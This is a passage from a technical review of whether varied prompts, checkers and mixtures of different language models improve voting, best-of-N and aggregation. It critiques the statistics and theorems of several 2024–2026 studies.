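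The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search for prompts that would correct these errors. The resulting ensemble makes twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. One specialized prompt is for finding the first invalid step, for example, and another is for checking whether the proof satisfies the conditions of every theorem it uses. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

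On the ProofBench proofs, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% with its best ordinary prompt to 85.2% with the ensemble. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The ensemble used twelve calls and the ordinary prompt used one, so some of these gains may come from voting alone.

The researchers therefore also ran the best single prompt twelve times. Averaged over three sets of proofs, the varied ensemble had higher balanced accuracy and gave more consistent verdicts than the repeated prompt, both for Qwen3.5-35B and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It did so even though the researchers gave the repeated prompt an advantage by choosing its voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt and running it once did no better than an ordinary prompt.

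Part of the gain in consistency follows from simple arithmetic. Let pᵢ be the probability that call i accepts a given proof, and let p̄ be the average over n calls. If the calls are independent, the number of acceptances has variance

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Repeating one prompt makes every pᵢ the same, so the last term is zero and the variance is as large as it can be for that average. Prompts with different pᵢ reduce it. If twelve identical calls each accept a proof with probability 0.75, at least eight accept it in about 84% of runs, so a verdict that requires eight acceptances sometimes changes between runs. If nine prompts always accept the proof and three always reject it, the average is still 0.75, but the number of acceptances is always nine.

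The higher accuracy probably comes from the prompts catching different errors. Steadier verdicts don't explain it, because a steady verdict can still be wrong. Earlier in the project, the researchers found twelve error-hunting prompts that together let gpt-oss-120b identify the errors in all but three of 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt alone identified them in 108. Some of the difference comes from having twelve attempts instead of one, but pairs of prompts also disagreed heavily, with two of them giving different verdicts on 51% of the proofs.

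The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble. The agent refined the ensemble over 30 rounds using 200 graded proofs, and the researchers chose among the best candidates with 400 more. They did not run a similar search for the best prompt to repeat. The 200 proofs also came from one of the three test sets. But the ensemble also helped models other than gpt-oss-120b, the only one used in the search, and it worked on the other two test sets, so it had not merely adapted to one model's answers on one set of proofs.

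### Solving olympiad problems

*Model Capability Dominates*, also from April 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author, Natapong Nitarach, entered the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), where programs have five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 99,999. Nitarach's system sampled up to eight attempts per problem from gpt-oss-120b at temperature 1. Each attempt could write and run Python code, and the final vote gave more weight to confident responses.

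Nitarach wrote three alternatives to the original prompt. One told the model to start with small cases, another to work backwards, and the third to classify the problem before solving it. The system then divided its eight attempts among the four prompts in different ways.

| Attempts with each prompt (original, small cases, backwards, classify) | Runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 21 | 39.3 on average |
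| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 38 |
| 0, 8, 0, 0 | 1 | 37 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0 | 1 | 39 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 1 | 36 |

Two of the three mixes scored higher than the baseline average, and the average of all three is 39.3, the same as the baseline. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion that performance falls monotonically with diversity, meaning that each increase in diversity lowers the score.

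Only the equal mix scored lower, and its score was within the normal range for this system. The 21 baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and four of them scored 38 or less. With that much variation, three runs can estimate the effect of mixing only to within about two problems in either direction. The data are consistent with a true loss of two problems out of 50, but also with a gain of two, which is 4 percentage points and as large as most of Dipper's advantages over repeated sampling. The experiment therefore showed no detectable gain from mixing and no evidence of consistent harm.

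The paper reports 21 baseline runs, but its complete log of submissions contains only 18 runs of the unmodified system. The three extra scores are 40, 40 and 38, the same as the scores of the three mixes, so the paper may have counted the mixes as baseline runs by mistake. Removing them leaves the mean at 39.3 and raises the standard deviation to 1.8, which hardly changes the comparison.

Nitarach treats another experiment as the critical test. If high-temperature sampling already supplies enough variety, varied prompts should help most at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the original prompt scored 38 and the equal mix scored 36, but each score comes from a single run, and two runs of the same system would typically differ by about that much.

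There is better evidence that the alternative prompts were weaker on their own. Besides the three in the table, Nitarach tried a prompt that began with code, which scored 41, 38 and 34 in three runs, and one that began with equations, which scored 39 in one run. The seven runs with these five prompts average 37.7, about 1.6 problems below the baseline. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

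If the alternative prompts really are weaker, the mixes did slightly better than the weighted average of their prompts. Weighting each prompt's eight-attempt score by its share of the mix gives 38.6, 38.2 and 37.8 for the three mixes, which scored 40, 40 and 38. Variety may have made up for some of the lost accuracy, but with one run per mix, the difference could also be chance.

The paper's title refers to a much larger effect, the difference between models. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also given eight attempts, scored 35, 28 and 30. Its average of 31 is about eight problems below that of gpt-oss-120b, which is too large a gap for run-to-run variation to explain.

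### A correlation estimate that cannot vary

*Model Capability Dominates* also offers an explanation for why mixing failed, but the explanation relies on a correlation formula that gives a negative number whatever the data. The paper uses the formula to estimate the correlation between attempts on individual problems. Because all 19 estimates are negative, it concludes that the attempts were already so diverse that varied prompts had nothing left to improve.

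Suppose v of the N attempts on a problem are correct, and let p̂ = v/N. The paper's estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs in which both attempts are correct. Substituting v = Np̂ turns it into p̂(Np̂ − 1)/(N − 1). Subtracting p̂² then gives

p̂ × [(Np̂ − 1) − (N − 1)p̂] / (N − 1) = −p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1)

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

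ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1)

The number of correct attempts cancels out. Eight attempts always give −0.143, whether one or seven of them are correct. Sixteen always give −0.067, and three always give −0.5. The paper reports exactly these values, though it describes −0.5 as the lowest possible value for three attempts rather than the only one.

The estimate is negative because it compares pairs of attempts with an average calculated from those same attempts. If four of eight attempts are correct, setting aside one correct attempt leaves three correct among the other seven, which is less than the overall average of one half. The same thing happens when drawing cards from a deck without replacement, so the negative estimate gives no information about how the model produced the attempts.

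The formula would not detect even copied attempts. If a program generated only four attempts, two of them correct, and duplicated each one, the formula would still give −0.143 for the eight results. It gives no estimate for problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because the denominator is zero.

The negative values also don't support the paper's inference that wrong answers were scattered across many numbers, because the formula uses only the count of correct attempts. Scattered errors are plausible when there are 100,000 possible answers, but checking for them requires counting how often the wrong answers match, as Althoubi's collision index does.

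Separate attempts at one problem under one prompt are already independent. A more useful test would run each prompt many times on the same problems and compare the most common wrong answers across prompts.

### What could reconcile the results?

The results may depend partly on how much the prompts differ. Shuffling examples or replacing one rationale made almost no difference once responses were sampled. Using new examples added about 3 points, and using new approaches sometimes added much more. But Nitarach's prompts also asked for different approaches, so knowing that prompts do this is not enough to predict whether they will help.

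Those prompts may have changed the model's attempts less than their names suggest. The original AIMO prompt already included instructions to consider several strategies, look for patterns, use concrete examples and try working backwards if stuck. Every attempt could also run code. Eight samples from that prompt could therefore contain most of the approaches that the mix assigned to separate attempts. New approaches could add more to the standard Blocksworld prompt.

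The quality of the new prompts fits the results better. On Blocksworld, where varied prompts gained a lot, each new prompt was at least 13 points more accurate than the standard one. In the AIMO study, where varied prompts gained nothing detectable, the alternatives appear to have been somewhat worse than the original. The earlier analysis of mixtures would predict this pattern. Some gains credited to diversity therefore come from replacing a poor prompt.

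The way researchers found the prompts may matter for the same reason. DIV-SE used validation questions to select its prompts, and the proof-judging project used graded proofs to search many candidates. Nitarach wrote the alternatives by hand. DiVeRSe is a partial exception because it gained from random sets of examples. However, its baseline may have scored low by chance.

Model strength may also explain some of the differences between results, but not all of them. GPT-4 had few errors left to correct on GSM8K, and DIV-SE raised its accuracy only from about 95% to 96.3%. A model can also be too weak to benefit. GPT-3.5 solved just 6% of the easier Blocksworld problems, and new approaches did not help because the model often broke the rules of the task. But varied prompts improved gpt-oss-120b's judgments of proofs in one 2026 olympiad study and had no detectable effect on its solutions to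 problems in the other. Model strength cannot explain that difference, since both studies used the same model.

The two tasks differ in how many wrong answers are possible. A solver can give any of 100,000 numbers, so its mistakes can split their votes even under a single prompt. A judge has only two verdicts, so all its mistakes on a given proof agree. If a lenient prompt usually leads the model to accept a certain flawed proof, more calls with that prompt will make acceptance more certain, but a stricter prompt can change the result. Prompts can also set how strict a judge should be, while no comparable instruction would point a solver to the right number.

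This explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies also differ in how carefully they chose their prompts, how they combined the votes and how many runs they made. An experiment would show which of these differences matters if it ran one model on both tasks with hand-written and searched prompts, and compared each set with repeated runs of the best single prompt.

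## Does diversity help more when a checker picks the answer?

Diversity helps more when a reliable checker picks the answer than when a vote does, because a checker can accept a correct answer that appears only once. A new prompt can therefore be useful even if most of its responses are wrong.

### One correct sample is enough

Some tasks have a nearly ideal checker. Programmers can run unit tests, which compare a program's outputs with known results. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean does this with a small trusted program called the kernel (*Fix, Not Just Resample*, 2026).

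Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of samples with the usual prompt and in 20% with a new one. Under both prompts, more than half the samples give the same wrong answer, so a vote over many samples fails with either prompt or any mixture of them. If each sample from a prompt is right with probability p, a perfect checker given N samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Samples | Usual prompt | Half from each prompt | New prompt |
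|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The usual prompt would need about 1,100 samples to match ten samples split between the two prompts.

On another problem, the usual prompt might be the better one, right 20% of the time against 0.1% for the new one. Splitting ten samples evenly between them would then lower the chance of success from 89% to 67%, but splitting a hundred would barely lower it. With a perfect checker, the harm from a poor prompt shrinks as you take more samples, whereas in a vote it can grow, as it did when two poor prompts outvoted a good one.

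### Why mixing prompts raises coverage

By the earlier argument about distinct answers, an ensemble of varied prompts is at least as likely to contain any given answer, including the correct one, as single-prompt ensembles are on average. Varied prompts therefore solve at least as many problems as the individual prompts do on average, though the best individual prompt may still do better.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, build a theorem on this argument. They compare the usual prompt with prompts drawn at random from a varied set, and they assume a perfect checker. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

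- Changing the prompt must change the chance of failure by at least some minimum amount, on average, for every problem that any of the prompts can solve.
- No new prompt can be much worse overall. For any number of samples, using one new prompt throughout may leave at most 1 + ε times as many problems unsolved as the usual prompt does, where ε is less than 1.

The theorem concludes that varied prompts leave no more problems unsolved in the limit of many samples, and that they approach their limit faster. Write F(N) for the share of problems still unsolved after N samples and L for its limit. The published inequality is

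F_varied(N) ≤ [F_usual(N) − L_usual] / (1 + C_N) + L_varied

where C_N is positive and grows with N.

This inequality is too strong. It fails for a single problem that the usual prompt never solves and a new prompt solves 20% of the time, even though both assumptions hold. F_usual(N) and L_usual are both 1 and L_varied is 0, so the formula gives varied prompts a failure rate of zero after one sample. The real rate for an equal mix is 90%. The conclusion about the limit still holds, because if any prompt in the set can solve a problem, enough samples will contain a solution.

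The two assumptions tend to conflict. A paraphrase keeps the model's accuracy but may hardly change which problems it solves. An unrelated instruction may change the model's responses by making them worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this by adding five kinds of text to GPT-4o-mini's prompts, including baking tips and the question repeated word for word. With 40 samples per problem, coverage was highest when the added text suggested a way to solve the problem. Baking tips and repetition did not help.

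### Gains with a perfect checker

The main experiments varied the prompt in several ways. Some prompts gave the model a role, such as "innovator" or "mentor", and others gave it a way of working, such as writing tests before the program. For another set of prompts, a model first suggested many ideas for solving the given problem, and each prompt included one of them. As a control, some prompts contained lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

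The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage with 100 samples per problem when the prompts included ideas. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and hidden unit tests check the answers. On the other two sets, the researchers compared each answer with the answer key.

| | Problems | Same prompt | Its own ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 200 | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |
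| MATH | 100 | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

The largest gains came when four different models supplied the ideas, so they do not show what one model can do with varied prompts. With its own ideas, GPT-4o-mini solved ten more problems on MMLU-Pro, three more on MATH and four more on HumanEval. The gains on MATH and HumanEval are small enough to be due to chance, although the model improved on all three benchmarks.

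The MMLU-Pro result is also hard to interpret because the test is multiple-choice. A model that guessed at random among ten options would almost certainly choose the right one at least once in 100 attempts. Varied prompts could therefore raise coverage just by spreading the guesses across more options, and outside a test there is no answer key to identify the correct guess with.

Programming gives stronger evidence, since a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck. On MBPP, a set of 399 basic programming problems, the results were:

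| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP, 100 samples | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Same prompt | 82.1% |
| Lines from "Jabberwocky" | 81.6% |
| Varied roles | 82.6% |
| Varied instructions on how to work | 89.9% |

Sampling with the instructions solved about 31 more problems than repeated sampling did. Random text and new roles made almost no difference, so changing the wording is not enough. But Wang, Chen and colleagues did not report 100 samples from the best single instruction, so some of the gain may come from one or two good instructions.

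They came closer to isolating the effect of variety in a test on HumanEval, using ideas from GPT-3.5. Coverage was noticeably lower when GPT-4o-mini received the same idea for all 100 samples than when it received 50 or 100 different ideas. A single idea may be wrong for the problem, but a large set is likely to include a good one, and the unit tests can identify the program it leads to.

Varied instructions and repeated sampling from one prompt both did better on HumanEval as the temperature rose, but the best result with varied instructions was still 2.6% above the best with one prompt. Varied instructions used about as many output tokens as repeated sampling. Generating ideas takes extra tokens, but prompts with ideas still solved more problems when the researchers counted those tokens. On MATH, with 50 samples and the answer key as checker, GPT-4o-mini's own ideas also beat Dipper's selected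 prompts with fewer tokens.

### When the gain disappears

Varied prompts gave no consistent improvement on MATH when a vote, rather than the answer key, picked the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain that spreading the samples over more answers helps coverage but can leave the correct answer without the most votes.

Stronger models also gained less on HumanEval:

| 100 samples | Same prompt | Its own ideas |
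|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The largest model had only six problems left to solve, so this test could hardly show a benefit. On APPS, a harder set of programming problems, the best combination of prompt changes raised Claude Sonnet 4's coverage by a relative 7.4%. The gain seems to depend more on how many problems remain unsolved than on the model's strength alone.

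### Problems that only one type of reasoning solved

An earlier study looked for problems that a model could solve only with a particular kind of prompt. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TypedThinker*, told Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to use one of four types of reasoning:

- deductive, which applies general rules to the case at hand
- inductive, which generalizes from specific cases
- abductive, which assumes a candidate answer and checks whether it fits
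- analogical, which draws on similar problems

They sampled ten solutions for each type of reasoning at a temperature of 1, on GSM8K, MATH and two logic benchmarks. On every benchmark, each type solved some problems that the others did not. They concluded that repeated sampling at a high temperature does not help when the type of reasoning is unsuitable.

Ten samples are too few for that conclusion. If four prompts each solve a problem 5% of the time, there is about a 34% chance that exactly one will solve it when given ten samples each. The problem would then seem to need one type of reasoning, although all four prompts are equally likely to solve it. The researchers also discarded correct solutions that the model did not classify as the intended type, which could make a type look unable to solve a problem it had solved.

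In their experiments, voting made little use of this variety. Five votes spread across the four types and a plain prompt averaged 38.8% over the four benchmarks, the same as five votes from one prompt. On MATH the mixture was slightly worse, at 12.7% against 13.6%. The mixture usually did worse on problems that only one or two types could solve, because the other types outvoted them, whereas a checker could have accepted their solutions.

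### Searching for proofs

Lean makes such solutions usable in mathematics, and researchers can vary the prompts directly. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) describes a schedule of 120 prompts that combines 15 proof openings with 8 hints. An opening is usually a Lean command, such as one that simplifies an expression, and a hint is a short comment, such as a suggestion to start by simplifying. The first 15 attempts use each opening once without a hint, so even a short search tries every opening.

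Lean's error messages provide another way to vary the prompt. When Lean rejects a step, it reports the reason, such as an unknown name or an unfinished goal. Adding this message to the prompt gives the model new information for repairing the step, whereas sampling again from the original prompt does not. *Fix, Not Just Resample* examines how a program should divide a fixed amount of time between repairs and new attempts.

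### Imperfect checkers

Most questions have no proof checker or complete set of tests, so best-of-N often relies on a scoring model that makes mistakes. For example, a checker might accept every correct solution but also 2% of wrong ones. After many samples, the program returns one of the accepted solutions at random. For the problem that the usual prompt solves 0.1% of the time and the new prompt solves 20% of the time, the returned solution is correct with the following probabilities.

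| | Usual prompt | Half from each | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checker that accepts 2% of wrong solutions | 5% | 85% | 93% |

Diversity still helps when the checker accepts some wrong answers, but a very rare correct answer is no longer enough, because the accepted wrong answers greatly outnumber it. When the usual prompt is the good one, adding the poor one lowers the result from 93% to 85%, and drawing more samples does not recover the loss.

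The damage is worse when a scoring model consistently rates a particular wrong answer above the correct one. If that answer makes up 2% of the samples, best-of-N returns it 18% of the time with ten samples and 87% of the time with a hundred. A vote would almost never return an answer this rare. More varied candidates can raise the chance of including a correct solution, but they can also introduce a mistake that the scoring model rates highly.

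Wang, Chen and colleagues analyze a milder case, in which each score is a solution's true quality plus random error. They assume that the correct solution's true quality exceeds that of every wrong one by at least γ, and that σ measures the size of the errors. The chance that the correct solution falls outside the k highest scores is then at most

(N − 1)/k × exp(−γ²/4σ²)

If γ is four times σ, this bound is about 18% for the top ten of 100 solutions. For the single highest-scoring solution, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The assumption about γ also excludes any scoring model that systematically scores a wrong answer above a correct one.

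Their experiment with an imperfect checker was similarly lenient. GPT-4o-mini scored its own solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers counted a success if any of the ten highest-rated solutions was correct. Varied prompts still helped, but a user who needs one answer would have to choose among those ten. In a stricter test by Hu and colleagues, a scoring model with 72 billion parameters picked a single answer, and varied prompts also beat repeated sampling.

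A checker's overall accuracy can be misleading, because the checker may do worst on the questions where its judgment matters most. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, took seven samples from one model and replaced one of their votes with another model's verdict. On programming problems, gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts were right 87% of the time overall, but in only 5 of the 14 cases where a single vote decided the result. Those 14 cases came from nine problems, and the experiment tested a vote rather than best-of-N. But on mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 86% of the time both overall and in the close cases.

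Combining a vote with a scoring model may limit the damage. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues study systems that may submit several answers. They prove that neither voting nor best-of-N scales as well as it should in that setting, and propose a method that draws on both. One simple combination would let the scoring model choose only among answers that appear several times. With ten samples, this would usually remove a wrong answer that has a 2% chance of appearing in each sample, but it would also remove a correct answer that only one prompt had produced.

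## Do different models make a more diverse ensemble?

Two different models choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, especially when both are accurate. A vote among several models is usually more accurate than its average member, but often less accurate than its best one. The vote is wrong less often when the models are chosen to make different mistakes, provided this doesn't mean using less accurate models.

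### How often two models share a mistake

A mix of models might vary more than one model under several prompts, because companies train their models separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two came from public leaderboards, with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face and 71 models answering 14,042 on Stanford's HELM. For the third, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions.

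| When both models in a pair were wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| They chose the same wrong answer | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Share of pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

On the resumes, a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65 between their deviations from human ratings. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

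Matching wrong answers more often than the random rate is only weak evidence that two models are related, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others and unrelated models could both choose them. Matching errors harm a vote whatever their cause.

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often, especially on HELM. According to the regression, two HELM models from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same change in accuracy raises agreement from 40% to 45%.

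This pattern makes it harder to build a diverse ensemble from the best models, because they are also the most alike. Part of this similarity may come from the tests. Accurate models miss fewer questions, and the ones they miss may have especially tempting wrong options. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are also counted as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues did not measure how often repeated samples from one model share a mistake, but Althoubi's collision index allows a rough comparison. Two wrong samples from the same Qwen3 model matched 59–77% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options, as most of the Hugging Face questions do. The 42% for pairs of different models is clearly lower, so using different models probably varies the errors more than resampling one model. But the Hugging Face models also varied widely in ability, which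 lowers their agreement.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

A vote among many models can still be less accurate than one of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| | Accuracy |
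|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote was about ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who did not know which model was best would have gained from using it. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the strongest models.

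An ensemble can lose to its best member even when its members' errors are independent. If three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time and make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right only 87% of the time. But if 15 models as accurate as those tested here made independent errors, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions, so shared errors explain most of the shortfall here.

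If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% in the last row is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively knows almost every answer.

Flawed questions also caused some of the shared errors, which more varied models would not fix. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

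### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers often use panels of language models to judge other models' outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

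The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The next table also includes a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI) and two tasks, choosing the better explanation of a story (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench).

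| | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the main test, the panel's accuracy was about 4.5 points above its members' average of 67.5%. As with the law questions, finding the best judge requires some labeled data.

Choosing judges from different companies lowered their correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for same-company pairs to an average of 0.39. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

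Kohli argues that shared difficulty explains little of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. This test assumes that the items people disagree on are also hard for models. If other items are hard for models, difficulty could explain more of the correlation than the test suggests.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes at 2.15 to 2.17. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. The experiment shows that the models stay correlated when all nine judges get the same new prompt. It did not test giving each judge a different prompt, or compare the nine judges with nine calls to the best one.

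### Choosing models that fail differently

Someone assembling an ensemble would like to know which models make different mistakes without first testing them on the task. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended chat prompts. Their measure relies on data compression. Two texts that share phrases and structure compress better together than separately, because a compression program can reuse patterns from one when it encodes the other.

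Let C(x) be the compressed size of response x, and let xy be the two responses joined together. The distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 800 bytes, the distance is (800 − 400)/500 = 0.8. If it compresses to 650 bytes, the responses have more in common and the distance is 0.5.

This distance also depends on how long the responses are and which characters they contain. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which keeps the length and characters but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. They then used regression to subtract the part of each original distance that the shuffled distances predicted. The remainder, which they call inferred generative-process diversity, reflects how the text is organized. It is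 calculated from text alone, so it does not reveal the computation inside a model.

Pairs of models with more of this diversity shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and for how much their responses differed in meaning. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. With accuracy held fixed, the average correlation between difference in meaning and shared errors was −0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero. Dipper selects prompts by how much they differ in meaning, though it compares instructions rather than responses.

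To test whether choosing models by this measure improves a vote, Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible ensembles of five models and took the 200 most diverse. They compared these with ensembles whose members were about as accurate and had similar gaps in accuracy between them. They matched the ensembles on half of each benchmark's questions and tested them on the other half, over 20 random splits. A regression corrected for the remaining differences in accuracy.

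A majority vote here gives an answer only when at least three of the five models agree. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions.

| Answers per 100 questions | Chosen for diversity | Equally accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, correct | 72.4 | 71.6 | +0.84 |
| Majority vote, wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 | −1.26 |
| Plurality vote, correct | 78.1 | 76.8 | +1.23 |
| Plurality vote, wrong | 14.6 | 15.7 | −1.10 |
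| Humanity's Last Exam, majority vote, correct | 11.2 | 12.4 | −1.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, majority vote, wrong | 42.7 | 47.0 | −4.32 |

Choosing for diversity removed about one in ten wrong majority votes. The 95% interval is −2.17 to −0.35 for the change in wrong answers and +0.10 to +1.57 for the change in correct answers. Without the final regression, the gain in correct answers would have looked more than twice as large, at 1.95.

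The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on every benchmark and more correct answers on all except Humanity's Last Exam, where they left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority. Disagreement prevented many wrong majorities, but probably also some of the few correct ones.

This is good evidence that error diversity helps when accuracy is held fixed, which most of the experiments with varied prompts could not show. But the benefit is small compared with the differences between models. In the diverse ensembles of five models, the average member was right on 65.5% of questions, the plurality vote on 78.1% and a single response from the best member on 84.7%. Tieman and Markou identified the best member from the half of the questions they did not use for scoring, so its advantage does not come from hindsight.

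### The dispute over Mixture-of-Agents

Voting does not work for open-ended requests such as essays, because no two responses are the same. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models, called proposers, each write a response, and another model, the aggregator, reads them all and writes a new one. Further layers can repeat the process. Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced this method in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) and argued that outputs from different models contribute more than repeated outputs from one.

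Their evidence came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 evaluator compares each response with one from GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested system wins, adjusted for response length. With the same aggregator, the system scored 61.3% using responses from six different proposers and 56.7% using six responses from one proposer.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* with the strongest of the six models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, as the only proposer. They called this version Self-MoA.

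| Source of the proposed responses | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| WizardLM only | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen1.5-110B only | 56.7% | not reported |

The 2024 paper already contained the result that undermines its conclusion. Its score for one repeated proposer matches its score for Qwen1.5-110B, and in a separate test of which models make good proposers, repeating WizardLM scored 63.8%, higher than the mix. The mix did better than repeating any of the other five models in that test, but in both papers it lost to repeating the best one.

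Li and colleagues also tested three small models with different specialties: general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They compared 13 mixtures, each with six responses, against six responses from the best specialist for each task, using the same aggregator throughout. The specialist did better than every mixture.

| | Best of 13 mixtures | Best specialist, six responses |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.9% | 69.0% |
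| Programming (CRUX) | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 67.6% | 68.4% |

The difference on MMLU is only about three questions in 3,000. The comparison also assumes that the user knows which kind of question is coming. When the three tests were combined and one model had to handle all of them, two of the 13 mixtures beat the best single choice, but by less than half a point.

Quality and variety both mattered in a regression that Li and colleagues fitted to about 70 sets of proposers per task. They formed the sets by changing the models and their temperature, and put quality and variety on a common scale to make their coefficients comparable.

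| Points gained from one standard deviation more of | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers' average accuracy | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Variety of their responses | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Variety helped at a given level of quality, as the theory of ensembles predicts, but quality helped more. Mixing should therefore work best when the models are equally good. In one such test on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B were almost equally accurate alone, at 66.4% and 66.2%. Six responses from Llama led to a score of 71.3%, and six from Qwen led to 69.0%. Three from each still did worse than six from Llama, at 70.7%. Mixing did help in another experiment, where adding Llama after the aggregator had processed 30 Qwen responses raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

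Mixing models of different sizes raises the same problem. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) combined proposers with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro and found that using a single size was generally more effective than mixing them.

### Does the aggregator explain the dispute?

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer a way to reconcile the two papers. They argue that variety pays off when a judge picks the best response, and is wasted when an aggregator blends all of them. Let M be the average quality of a team's responses, O the expected quality of its best response, and s the judge's skill, from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one. Then the chosen response has expected quality

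sO + (1 − s)M

Suppose one strong model averages 70 points, while a mixed team's responses average 64 and the best of them averages 76. The mixed team scores higher if s is above (70 − 64)/(76 − 64) = 0.5.

This threshold holds only if repeated responses from one model are all equally good, so that a judge gains nothing by choosing among them. They often are not, as the large gap between coverage and single-response accuracy on mathematics shows. If the best of the strong model's repeated responses averaged 73 in this example, the judge's skill would have to exceed 0.67.

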